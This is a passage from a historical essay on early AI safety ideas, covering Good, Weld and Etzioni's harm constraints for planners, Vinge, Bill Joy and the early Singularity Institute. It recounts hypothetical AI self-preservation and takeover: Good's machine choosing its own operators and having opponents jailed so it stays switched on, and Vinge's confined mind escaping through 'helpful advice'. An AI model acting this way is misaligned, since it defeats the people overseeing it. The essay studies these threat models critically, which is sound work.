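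Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He offered this proviso as a safeguard, and thought it curious that hardly anyone made the point outside science fiction. As a plan, though, it begins too late, because people can ask the machine how to control it only after they have built it, and a machine that answers truthfully is already mostly under control. In 1959 he had told designers to give the machine its aim beforehand, but in 1965 he left a large part of the problem to the machine.

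In 1982, Good was still drawn to the idea of building the ultraintelligent machine first and asking it to answer the questions an ethical machine would raise. In a passage that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he noted that philosophers had worked for 2,500 years without settling these questions, and that nobody could rule out this approach.

### The association and the off switch

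By 1970 Good had moved to Virginia Tech. In a paper that year, he sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and mentioned a scheme for "press-button peace" through computerised cooperation between countries. He gave the association one clause. He wrote that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine in the near future was small, the repercussions would be so enormous, "good or bad", that it was not too early to consider them.

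This is the same reasoning as the megakeynes, but better applied. A small chance of an enormous result is a good reason to pay a few people to think about it, though a doubtful reason to build something when the result may be a catastrophe. Paying them costs little, and their work helps whether the result would be good or bad.

Good was vague about what the association would do. In the paper's abstract he described its job as "dealing with the dangers", which would require engineers, but in the text he wrote only of "considering" the matter, which would require little more than discussion. He named no founder, members or source of money, and he does not seem to have tried to start it himself.

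Good did give readers a reason to think that safeguards needed discussing, in the best passage on control in any of the four texts. Some people had suggested keeping a hand on the power switch. Good answered with a story, which Muehlhauser quotes in full. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and recommend paying them well. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and eventually have them imprisoned or executed.

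The switch works throughout this story, but the people who could use it stop wanting to, and later lose access to it. Each early step is advice that a sensible manager might accept, and by the time anyone sees where the advice was leading, the machine's robots control the power supply. Unlike Wiener's operators, Good's might understand what the machine is doing, but they want to keep earning their salaries.

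Good's story assumes that the machine wants to stay on, which he did not explain, and that people let one machine advise them on staffing, public opinion and the police. Someone could stop the sequence of events early by refusing to let the machine choose its own operators. Still, the story shows that an off switch is not a complete answer, and Good used it only for that purpose. He concluded that people should keep an eye on the "motivation" of the machines, "just as we should with politicians."

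Good had a stranger view of human extinction than most people who later took up the subject, because he could take it seriously without thinking it the worst possible outcome. He wrote that if machines replaced people and could not be conscious, theirs would be "a zombie world", complex but pointless, because nobody would be there to take an interest. He gave that world a utility of zero and preferred it to societies in which most people lived in misery while a few lived in pomp, which he thought had negative utility.

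### A change of mind in 1998

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good, then in his eighties, its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biographical note. He wrote one, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant and close friend, later gave a copy to Barrat, who was researching a book on the dangers of AI. In the note Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and said he now suspected that the word "survival" should be "extinction". He thought that people were lemmings and that international competition made it impossible for them to prevent the machines from taking over.

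Barrat calls this a U-turn. He was writing a book that argued in the same direction, but the words he quotes are Good's own. It is less clear how much Good's view had changed. He had written about extermination in 1959 and an uncertain sign in 1965, so he already knew of the danger, and "suspects" is a cautious word even in a playful note. His view of rivalry between countries changed more. In 1962 he had imagined the American and Russian machines meeting at a summit and settling their differences by becoming one machine. By 1998 he thought that the race to build such machines would itself make them impossible to control.

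### What became of the proposal

Good had hoped that the safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980, but that year passed without the discussion or the association. His forecasts cannot have helped. In 1959 he had guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from the early 1970s to the late 1980s. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built by the end of the twentieth century. By 1980, his date of 1978 had already passed. An organisation with a similar purpose, the Singularity Institute, appeared in 2000, but its founders showed no sign of having taken the idea from him.

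Like Vinge, Julius Lukasiewicz remembered the 1965 paper. In 1974 he wrote, in words very close to Good's, that human survival "may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". In a 2012 online exchange, one participant recalled that the 1970 paper had been briefly famous because Good let slip details of his secret war work with Turing, but that its proposal "fell into the void". The same person found it odd that "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", an article due out that year, would be the first to cite the paper for its discussion of superhuman machines.

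The speaker was probably one of that article's two authors, since Muehlhauser had asked the same community of readers for comments on it in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*. The claim is somewhat too strong, because the chapter in which Muehlhauser and Helm cite the 1970 paper also came out in 2012. The article was therefore at best one of two, and Muehlhauser co-wrote both. Good's own later papers may also contain an earlier citation. Still, the claim is probably about right as a measure of neglect, since for some forty years hardly anyone used the paper for what Good said was his main purpose in writing it.

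The texts took some work to find. In *Free research help editing and article downloads*, a forum thread where volunteers fetched papers for one another, one person asked for the 1959 talk and said they didn't know where to look for an IBM research report that old. Another asked for the 1970 paper, which was behind a paywall. Muehlhauser's timeline then made long extracts from the 1970 paper freely available, along with the 1959 passage about giving machines the aim of serving people. He hoped the history would reduce "unwarranted hero worship" by showing how many people had contributed to the ideas, and would help estimate how often people reach such conclusions independently.

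The recovery somewhat distorted Good's ideas, in the way Skinner complained about. Muehlhauser gave each extract a heading in the vocabulary of 2012, and he put the zombie world under one that made it an example of "pointless" optimisation, in which a machine relentlessly pursues a worthless goal. But Good was worried about consciousness in that passage. His machines might have excellent goals and lead complex and interesting lives, but those lives would still be pointless if nobody experienced them.

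One reader objected that the timeline was cherry-picked because it left out the many informed people who doubted the whole idea. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the idea before 1993. Samuel had done so in *Science* in 1960, as had the editor whose note follows Good's 1962 essay, which the timeline lists among its references.

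## Weld and Etzioni's 1994 call to computer scientists

Wiener and Good worried mostly about machines that nobody had built, but in the early 1990s Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington was building programs that could already do some damage. His "softbots" (software robots) carried out users' requests by issuing commands in Unix, an operating system in which a short command can permanently delete a file. At the 1994 AAAI conference, Etzioni and his colleague Daniel Weld asked other AI researchers to work out how to stop such programs from harming the people they served.

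Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, begin with two machines that do what someone has told them to do. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller, some tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A softbot whose user wants less than 90 per cent of the disk in use deletes irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. These are Wiener's bottle factory on a small scale, and nothing in them requires a machine cleverer than its user. (Etzioni later became a well-known sceptic about the dangers of superintelligence.)

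Weld and Etzioni warned that "society will reject autonomous agents" unless researchers have a credible way to make them safe. Even a researcher unconcerned about humanity's future could accept this as a reason to act, because nobody wants to install a program that loses files. The warning is weaker as a prediction, since people tolerate a lot of unreliable software when it is useful enough.

The title refers to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. According to Clarke, whose two-part article on what Asimov's laws imply for information technology had appeared months earlier, Asimov formulated three laws of robotics with his editor John W. Campbell in 1940. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. The second requires it to obey orders, except where they conflict with the first. Weld and Etzioni wanted Asimov's ranking, which puts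 avoiding harm above obedience.

### Defining harm for a planner

Weld and Etzioni asked how a programmer can define harm formally, how an agent can avoid it without an impossible amount of computation, what the agent should do when avoiding harm conflicts with its task, and when it should stop a person from harming herself. They worked out technical answers to the first three questions for one kind of program, the classical planner.

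A classical planner starts with a description of the world, a goal and a list of actions. Each action is listed with the conditions it needs and the changes it makes. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. It assumes that the description is complete and correct, that only the listed actions change the world, and that each has exactly the effects listed for it.

The obvious way to represent harm was a utility function, which scores states of the world by how good they are. A utility function can express almost any trade-off, but it requires the planner to find the best plan instead of any acceptable one. In the worst case, the planner must examine every possible plan. Another option was to have the agent prove, in a general logic of time, that each action was harmless before taking it, but this would also take far too long. Engineers could instead build safe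 reflexes into an agent by hand, but they would have to redo the work for every new goal and for every user with a different idea of harm.

Weld and Etzioni settled for something less expressive and much cheaper. The user gives the planner two kinds of constraint, each containing a condition C. Call the state of the world at the start W₀, the state after the jth action Wⱼ, and the state at the end Wₙ. The constraints then mean the following, for every file or other object that C could apply to:

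- **dont-disturb(C):** if C is true in W₀, it must be true in every Wⱼ.
- **restore(C):** if C is true in W₀, it must be true in Wₙ, unless the goal itself requires C to be false.

The user's orders rank below the first kind and above the second. For example, an agent should refuse to destroy valuable files no matter who orders it, but it should not refuse a job just because it would have to leave a drawer open.

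Both definitions take into account the conditions when the agent begins, so the agent must avoid causing new harm but need not repair existing harm. For example, if a constraint protects a user's files from other readers and one file is already readable at the start, the agent can leave that file as it is. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so no set of these constraints can contradict itself. If rules instead require a condition to hold regardless of the starting state, no general procedure can always determine whether a set of them is consistent.

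### From a request to a safe plan

Weld and Etzioni give the example of a softbot whose user has a full disk and wants disk use below 90 per cent. The user has given the softbot one dont-disturb constraint, which is that every file must either be on backup tape or exist on the disk.

The planner considers the command "rm paper.tex", which deletes a paper the user is writing. Before it adds the command to the plan, it compares each effect of the command with the constraint. The effect here is that paper.tex no longer exists on the disk, which breaks the constraint if paper.tex is not on tape. It isn't, so the planner tries four repairs:

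| Repair | When it works | For paper.tex |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Fails, because the file exists |
| Confront | The effect occurs only in some circumstances, which the planner can prevent | Fails, because the command always deletes the file |
| Evade | The planner can make sure the effect does not break the constraint | Works, if it copies the file to tape |
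| Refuse | Always, but the planner must look for another way to reach the goal | Possible, if it can free the space elsewhere |

If the planner chooses to evade, the plan becomes "copy paper.tex to tape, then delete it". The file is in both places after the first action and still on tape after the second, so the constraint holds throughout. If the computer had no tape drive and nothing else to delete, the agent would have to refuse the request.

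A restore constraint, by contrast, is applied only after the planner has found a way to achieve the user's goal. Suppose the user wants to print a compressed file and has told the agent to leave compressed files compressed. The planner first plans to uncompress the file and send it to the printer. It then checks for violations of the constraint and adds a final step that compresses the file again. If it could find no way to restore the file, the agent would print it anyway.

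The planner checks for mess only after it has chosen actions that reach the goal, and it does not then reconsider them. It may therefore pick an action that makes a permanent mess when another would have reached the goal without making any. Weld and Etzioni knew of this flaw but had not encountered it in the cases they investigated. They thought this was because most actions are easy to reverse, at least on a computer or in a kitchen.

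The safety check takes little computation. Its time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the number of parts in the constraint, so an action with five effects and a constraint with two parts needs about ten comparisons. Ruling out actions can speed up the search for a plan by leaving fewer plans to examine, but it can also make the planner search much deeper for a safe plan, or search forever.

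### What somebody has to know in advance

The agent avoids only the harms that somebody has listed. Even the constraint about tape leaves a gap, because it protects a file from deletion but not from changes to its contents. If the planner had a command that emptied a file without removing it, it could blank out paper.tex, free the same amount of space and still satisfy the constraint. The user could add constraints about the file's contents and perhaps its ownership, but nothing in the method shows when the list is complete. Weld raised the problem again in a later talk. According to I-Connect007's *Be Careful What You Tell Your Robot to Do, Expert Warns*, he asked how anyone could tell a robot what constitutes harm, and imagined one that locks the cat, or its owner, out of the house to keep the place from getting messy.

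The agent's model of the world must also be accurate. If the model assumes that copying a file to tape always works, but the tape is faulty, the planner will follow every rule and still delete the only version. If a colleague edits the file after it is copied but before it is deleted, the edits are lost. Weld and Etzioni said the most important assumptions to weaken were complete information and an unchanging world. Their paper ends with more questions than answers, and they did not claim to have found the right way to formalise Asimov's law.

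One of these concerned waste. An agent making an omelette must break some eggs, but under a rule to break as few as possible, the planner would have to go back to comparing every plan. Another, the fourth of their original questions, concerned people who harm themselves. They suggested that a constraint could name whose actions it covered, so an agent could tidy up after Sam or prevent Sam from deleting his own files. They also guessed that users would find this "extremely annoying", and that an agent with such a duty might neglect useful work to watch for danger.

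Robot designers still struggle with both halves of Asimov's law. *AutoRT* (2024) describes a system that uses large AI models to direct many robots under a "constitution" adapted from Asimov. The constitution leaves out the words "through inaction", partly because the robots can do so little. The rest is mostly a list of specific prohibitions, such as handling knives or lifting anything heavier than a book. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) tries to draw the constraints from law, and in one test a robot has to adapt when a nearby rule sign changes colour. This approach leaves legislators, who have more experience with the task, to list harms, but someone must still translate the law into terms a planner can use.

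### The replies

A few researchers answered the 1994 paper directly, though it is unclear how many cited it before 2015. Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000) applied the call to agents that learn. Such an agent may obey a rule when its designers test it but break the rule after learning has changed its behaviour. Gordon therefore looked for quick ways to check whether an agent still obeys a rule after learning, so that it could limit what it learned or repair itself. Her example was "Never delete a user's file", which is easier to check than Weld and Etzioni's constraint but would also forbid their safe plan.

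Pynadath and Tambe (2002) subtitled *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* "A Response to the Call to Arms." Both had worked on adjustable autonomy, in which an agent can hand a decision back to a person. In 2009 *The First Law of Robotics* appeared again in a collection on safety and security in multi-agent systems. The call got a real response, more than Good's association ever did, but it came from people who already worked on agents and did not create a field.

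The people who revived the subject in the mid-2010s knew the paper. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, who drafted the research priorities attached to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter, quoted its warning about society rejecting unsafe agents in introducing their section on robust AI. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, cite it only in a short list of earlier calls for safety work, where they remark that it deals mainly with classical planning. They do not cite it in their discussion of side effects, the damage a system does while pursuing something else, although that is the subject of the 1994 paper. There they ask how to avoid such damage "without manually specifying everything the robot should not disturb", the problem Weld and Etzioni had left unsolved.

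Weld and Etzioni's definition of harm carried over more easily than their method, which relies on a programmer's list of the effects of each action. A system that learns from data usually has no such list, so the later researchers had a good reason to start again.

### Machine ethics and the name "AI safety"

In the 2000s, much of the research on how machines should treat people was called machine ethics, which aims to build AI systems that make appropriate moral choices. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, explain its origin in terms close to Wiener's: as machines become more autonomous, people have fewer chances to intervene in time and must rely on the machines to choose well. Limits on computation affected this work too. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen argued in 2008 that if an ethical theory takes too long to apply in an emergency, a machine may need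 an approximation that takes less computation.

Some of this research used Asimov's laws as a convenient test. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a robot that shares a space with a person and some dangerous objects. When the person seems about to walk into danger, the robot's planner proposes points where the robot could cut across the person's path, and the robot ranks them by how far each would keep the person from harm. This behavior follows the "inaction" half of the First Law, which is manageable here because the designers have already marked which objects are dangerous.

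Robin Murphy and David Woods thought Asimov's laws wrongly placed responsibility on robots. Ohio State University's *Want responsible robotics start with responsible humans* reports that they wrote three replacement laws, which hold the organisations that develop and deploy robots responsible. Their approach is relevant to the weak point in Weld and Etzioni's method, which depends entirely on whoever writes the constraints.

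Weld and Etzioni used the term "agent safety", which is close to the modern "AI safety". They called an agent "safe" if it kept to its dont-disturb constraints, and asked how agent safety was related to software safety, an existing branch of engineering. A year later, M. Rodd published an article called "Safe AI—is this possible?" in the journal *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence*.

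Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, says he coined the term "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering", and "AI Safety" for short, in 2010 and presented the idea at a conference the next year (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker 2016, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*). The co-author, M. S. Spellchecker of Microsoft, is presumably a joke. According to the paper, the usual names before then were machine ethics and "Friendly AI", Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for superhuman AI designed to have goals that are good for people.

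Yampolskiy has an interest in being credited, but his claim is fairly modest. He claims the first use in a peer-reviewed publication, allows that someone may have used the phrase informally earlier, and credits Rodd with "Safe AI" in a footnote. *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, which dates an early sense of the term to the mid-2000s, may be describing the idea before it had the name, or the informal use that Yampolskiy allows for. Either way, the name took several years to spread. The earliest clearly dated example he gives of someone else using it is from August 2014.

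## Vernor Vinge and Bill Joy: public alarm from 1993 to 2000

A year before Weld and Etzioni asked researchers to make software agents safe, Vernor Vinge told a more general audience that nobody could keep superhuman machines safe for long. Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly different version that winter. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published a much more famous warning in *Wired* and asked scientists to give up some lines of research.

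### A forecast with dates

Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence was created before 2005 or after 2030.

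Vinge called the arrival of superhuman intelligence the Singularity because he thought it would force people to discard their existing models of the world. He took the idea of an intelligence explosion from I. J. Good but complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that a machine that much more intelligent than people would no more be their tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

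Vinge's dates depended largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a 1992 workshop, most participants thought computers were ten to forty years away from the raw power of a human brain. A few suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If they were right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up".

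Hardware kept improving, and Vinge's forecast has held up better than most. His thirty years ran out in 2023, but his outer limit of 2030 is still ahead. In January 2026, Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI more capable than everyone might be only one or two years away. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a product to sell, but he also had some evidence. One of Anthropic's models had done better than any human candidate on an interview the company often gives to engineers.

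Vinge, who died in 2024, was probably less right about how it would happen. He expected the decisive step to surprise even the researchers involved, and imagined one of them protesting, "But all our previous models were catatonic!" So far, progress has come in many public steps, and most of the models have worked to some degree.

### Confinement and rules

The engineer Eric Drexler had argued in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* that people could use superhuman machines safely by physically confining them or building rules into them. Vinge thought neither method would work.

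Vinge argued against confinement by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for the masters. He had little doubt that over some years the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. The masters could protect themselves by never acting on the advice, but then they would have no reason to keep the prisoner. Confinement is therefore weak because people want to use what the machine tells them. The analogy is less convincing about speed, since a prisoner with limited information about the outside world may not be able to work out an escape however long he thinks.

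Vinge allowed that people might build something like Asimov's laws into a machine. But he thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less capable than a machine without them, and that competition would then favour the more dangerous machines. He applied the same reasoning to bans, which he thought would merely ensure that somebody else got the technology first.

Vinge's argument depends on how much the rules would reduce a machine's ability. If researchers could make a safe machine nearly as capable as an unsafe one, competition would do much less harm. His reasoning therefore supports safety research quite well, but he did not call for it. He wrote that people could still influence how the Singularity began. He compared this to starting an avalanche with a small push, and said it might not be clear which push was right.

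The research Vinge did propose was on "intelligence amplification", the use of computers to make people more intelligent. His suggestions included letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments and connecting computers to the brains of stroke patients. He had hoped to find clearly safer routes to superhuman intelligence among these projects, but in the end he was sure only that they deserved consideration and might give people more options. He found some of them a little scary.

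### What made Joy's three technologies different

Joy had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and co-founded Sun. Markoff (2000) reported that warnings about unbridled progress had typically come from social critics or scientists outside the mainstream, so a warning from a leading computer researcher was newsworthy.

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) traces Joy's alarm to 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book in which people achieve near immortality by merging with robots. The passage that troubled Joy most described people letting machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". Unlike Good's machine, which manipulated its operators, these machines trick no one. The passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber,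 whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered him criminally insane but thought the argument needed an answer.

Joy's argument covered genetics, robotics and nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. Building nuclear weapons had required rare materials and well-guarded secrets, at least for a time. Joy thought that small groups or even individuals could misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone, which he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

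He also thought the products could copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, but one robot can become many. If a terrorist or a careless laboratory made just one device that copied itself every hour, and each copy did the same without running out of material, there would be about a million devices after 20 hours and a trillion after 40.

Joy gave less support for his warning about robots than for his warning about engineered diseases. He expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought it was "only a small step" from an intelligent robot to a species of robots that made improved copies of themselves, but he did not explain why the step was small.

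Joy's contrast with nuclear weapons applies much better to the people who use AI than to the people who build it. Building the most capable systems takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and Amodei wants democracies to deny those chips to authoritarian governments, a policy that would be pointless if knowledge alone were enough to build such systems. But once a company has built a system, anyone can rent it, and Amodei fears that it could guide a person of average ability through making a biological weapon.

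### Relinquishment

Joy considered two alternatives before he settled on relinquishment. One was to colonise space, but that would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow the colonists. The other was to build defences, such as the planetary immune system Drexler had proposed, in which tiny machines would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that it might attack living things instead. He extended the objection to shields against robotics and genetic engineering, and claimed that the side effects of developing any such shield would be at least as dangerous as the threat.

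Joy claimed that developing defenses against dangerous technologies would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. This is too broad, since developing a vaccine is usually much less dangerous than the disease. But his argument for relinquishment depended on it, because if defensive research could work safely, giving up the technologies would not be "the only realistic alternative".

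Joy's precedent was biological weapons, which the United States had given up unilaterally and a 1972 treaty had banned. He admitted that inspection would have to go much further this time, into private companies and computer networks, and would somewhat weaken privacy and the protection of trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to swear an oath like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke the rules.

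The ban on biological weapons is a weaker precedent than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and secretly kept a large weapons programme. Governments had also given up a kind of weapon, while Joy wanted companies to give up knowledge that might cure diseases and make them rich.

### Testing the replies

People in Silicon Valley were mostly unmoved. Chaudhry (2000), in *Valley to Bill Joy*, quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who said that people turning into robots was "both inevitable and desirable". The nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle called relinquishment foolish because other countries might develop the technology anyway.

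Kurzweil replied more sympathetically in *Promise + Peril* (2000), where he shared Joy's concerns and said he often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. But he thought abandoning whole fields would deny treatments to the sick and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have all the expertise. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up only particular dangerous designs. For example, they could agree not to build machines that can replicate in a natural environment, or require each machine to fetch its copying instructions from a secure central computer. Max More answered in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* that less cautious developers would refuse even this.

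Anthropic now does something similar to fine-grained relinquishment. It sells access to its models but runs filters that block answers about biological weapons, which adds close to 5 per cent to the running costs of some models. Amodei worries that companies could drop such filters to save money. More and Vinge raised the same objection, though Vinge had a much larger handicap in mind than 5 per cent.

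Kurzweil also put his faith in defensive technology, citing computer viruses as his example. Defences had kept the damage from viruses to well under a thousandth of the benefit of computer networks, despite fears that viruses would destroy them. He argued that deadlier threats would provoke a much stronger response, though even a strong response can come too late. Amodei has some hope that defenders can keep up with attackers in computing, but much less in biology, where a disease spreads by itself while people have to organise testing and vaccination for whole populations. By 2024, in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, Kurzweil acknowledged that AI poses a particular problem, because a system general enough to stop an attack could also carry one out.

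John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought Joy had overlooked people's influence on technology. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) recalled that futurists of the 1950s had expected a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties had nearly halted the spread of nuclear power. Consumers were doing the same to genetically modified food. They compared Joy to Thomas Malthus, who had predicted mass starvation and whose warning had helped people prevent it.

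This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can control technology, but nuclear power was an easy case. Reactors are large and governments license them. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl frightened people without destroying civilisation, so there was time to react. Joy feared accidents that would leave no such time. If the comparison with Malthus is right, somebody has to act on the alarm, as Joy wanted.

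Brown and Duguid's claims about AI have held up less well. They wrote that robots could not learn "in any significant way" and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's command of language. Those claims were reasonable in 2000 but no longer hold, and they were the main reason Brown and Duguid thought worries about robots were premature.

Michael Dertouzos, who led MIT's computer science laboratory, made a different objection in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. He argued that people have never been able to judge where a technology is heading, so they should not renounce one based on reasoning alone. But if he was right, people also cannot be confident that a technology will be harmless.

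### Why no AI research programme followed

*Wired*'s introduction to the letters about Joy's essay mentions members of Congress, President Clinton's inner circle and Nobel laureates among those who had joined the debate. The essay also reached people already thinking about superhuman AI. On the day the *Washington Post* published Garreau (2000), *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, a subscriber forwarded the report to SL4, a mailing list on the subject.

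The best explanation is that Joy asked for restraint, which gave a computer scientist who agreed with him a reason to stop working, or to report a colleague, but no research problem to work on. Joy had also argued that defensive research would be as dangerous as the threat. The researchers who engaged with him tended to treat him as an opponent. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues (2006), who wanted to use formal logic to ensure that robots behave ethically, cited Joy's "highly influential" argument as the pessimistic view they had to answer. Bill Hibbard complained in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* that Bringsjord's symposium paper discussed Joy's concerns only to rebut them. Joy may have encouraged a little safety research by provoking people to prove him wrong.

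AI was also only one of the three dangers Joy warned about, and the other two got more attention. Joy seems to have worried most about biology. In early 2001, according to a press report forwarded to the Extropians' mailing list as *Re: Bill Joy again*, he suggested that science should perhaps stop manipulating genes, even if a therapy might save a child with cancer. In Washington, the debate continued over nanotechnology, for which the government had just started a large funding programme. Kurzweil later gave a House of Representatives committee his *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*. In *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, Pethokoukis raises the possibility that fears like Joy's kept the programme from pursuing Drexler's self-copying machines, though many scientists doubted that such machines could work at all. If Pethokoukis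 is right, Joy got some of the relinquishment he asked for, but in nanotechnology rather than AI.

Joy left no organisation behind either. He raised the issues twice at Aspen Institute events and proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take them up alongside its work with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists had discussed arms control since 1957. He kept his job at Sun, where he worked on more reliable software. The lack of an organisation helps explain why the attention faded, but not why so little research followed. Weld and Etzioni had not founded one, yet a few researchers took up their call because it contained a technical question.

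Few people say that Joy's essay brought them to AI safety. Amodei comes closest. He read it when it came out and, recalling it 25 years later, writes that it had "a profound impact" on him, but he does not say that it led him to work on AI. He introduces his fears about biological weapons with a long quotation from Joy about the power that new technologies could give to "extreme individuals", and he takes a section title from the same passage. He says he rejected broad relinquishment when he first read the essay, and he still does. In January 2026 he called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable".

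## The Singularity Institute from 2000 to 2014

According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, a few months after *Wired* published Joy's essay. They told the tax authorities that its main purpose was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", one of the technologies Joy wanted scientists to give up. Yudkowsky, who was 20 and self-taught, wanted such a machine as soon as possible. About two years later, he concluded that his plan would have led to catastrophe.

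### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky found his first audience on the Extropians' mailing list, whose members discussed life extension, nanotechnology and superhuman machines, mostly with enthusiasm. Max More, who urged Joy's readers to embrace technology, had co-founded the group, and Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson also wrote to the list. On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky sent it "The Plan to Singularity", a strategy for bringing superhuman AI about. A month later came SL4, a mailing list for people whom such ideas no longer shocked. (The name means "Shock Level Four". Yudkowsky joked that telling people about ideas four levels beyond what they were used to "can get you burned at the stake".)

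In 1997 Eliezer Yudkowsky believed that a superintelligence would be moral simply because it was intelligent. He reconstructed his reasoning in 2008 in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He had thought that if life has no meaning, no action is better than any other, so that possibility can't affect what anyone should do. If life has a meaning, people should build something clever enough to find it, because philosophers had failed to do so in 2,500 years. I. J. Good had been drawn to much the same idea in 1982.

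Write p for the probability that life has no meaning. If it has one, let B be the value of building the machine and N the value of not building it. Then:

expected gain from building = p × 0 + (1 − p) × (B − N)

He was right to ignore p, because unless p is 1, it has no effect on whether the gain is positive. That depends entirely on whether B is larger than N, and on that question he had only the assumption that any sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and then feel bound to do it.

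Yudkowsky gave up this position in stages. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) asked whether a superhuman mind would be "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring" and described a design meant to make it benevolent, in which the machine would treat its current goals as a rough guess at the right ones and use what its programmers told it as evidence to improve the guess. In 2016, Stuart Russell described a robot based on a similar idea, which starts out unsure what a person wants, though nothing suggests that Russell got the idea from Yudkowsky. But Yudkowsky still planned to go ahead at full speed. He later wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that in 2001 he found new justifications for the same plan each time someone challenged it.

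Yudkowsky dates the real change in his thinking to late 2002. By then he had come to see intelligence as a process that steers the world towards a small target among a vast number of possible outcomes, and he realized that hardly any of those targets would be good for people. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he wrote that he had never really believed failure could happen to him. He now thought the only safe rule would have been "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

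This is a very demanding rule. A commenter who appears to be Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, objected that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete design for an AI would probably miss important things. He also thought that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so somebody less careful would build one first. Another reader answered that there was no point in being first with a machine that did harm. Both were probably right, which put the institute in an awkward position, because it needed to understand machines that nobody knew how to build and was afraid to help anyone build them.

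Yudkowsky's account is a memoir written six years afterwards, and he tends to draw dramatic lessons. The institute was slower to change than he was. In 2007 it made Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer, its director of research, and in 2008 it helped found OpenCog, his project to build a general AI. It was still supporting his work in 2010.

### Why a clever machine need not be kind

The best-known statement of Yudkowsky's mature view is "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter in a 2008 collection on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. Yudkowsky (2006) opened a draft of the chapter by warning that the greatest danger of AI was "that people conclude too early that they understand it".

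Yudkowsky thought the most common mistake people made was to imagine a machine's mind as a version of their own. Humans share a brain design and a set of emotions because they share an evolutionary history, which a machine lacks. A machine could be extremely good at working out how to reach a goal, and the goal could be almost anything. It could also be dangerous without resenting anyone. In 2010, he and his colleagues argued that people need energy and materials to survive, and that a powerful machine whose goals did not include human survival would have other uses for those resources.

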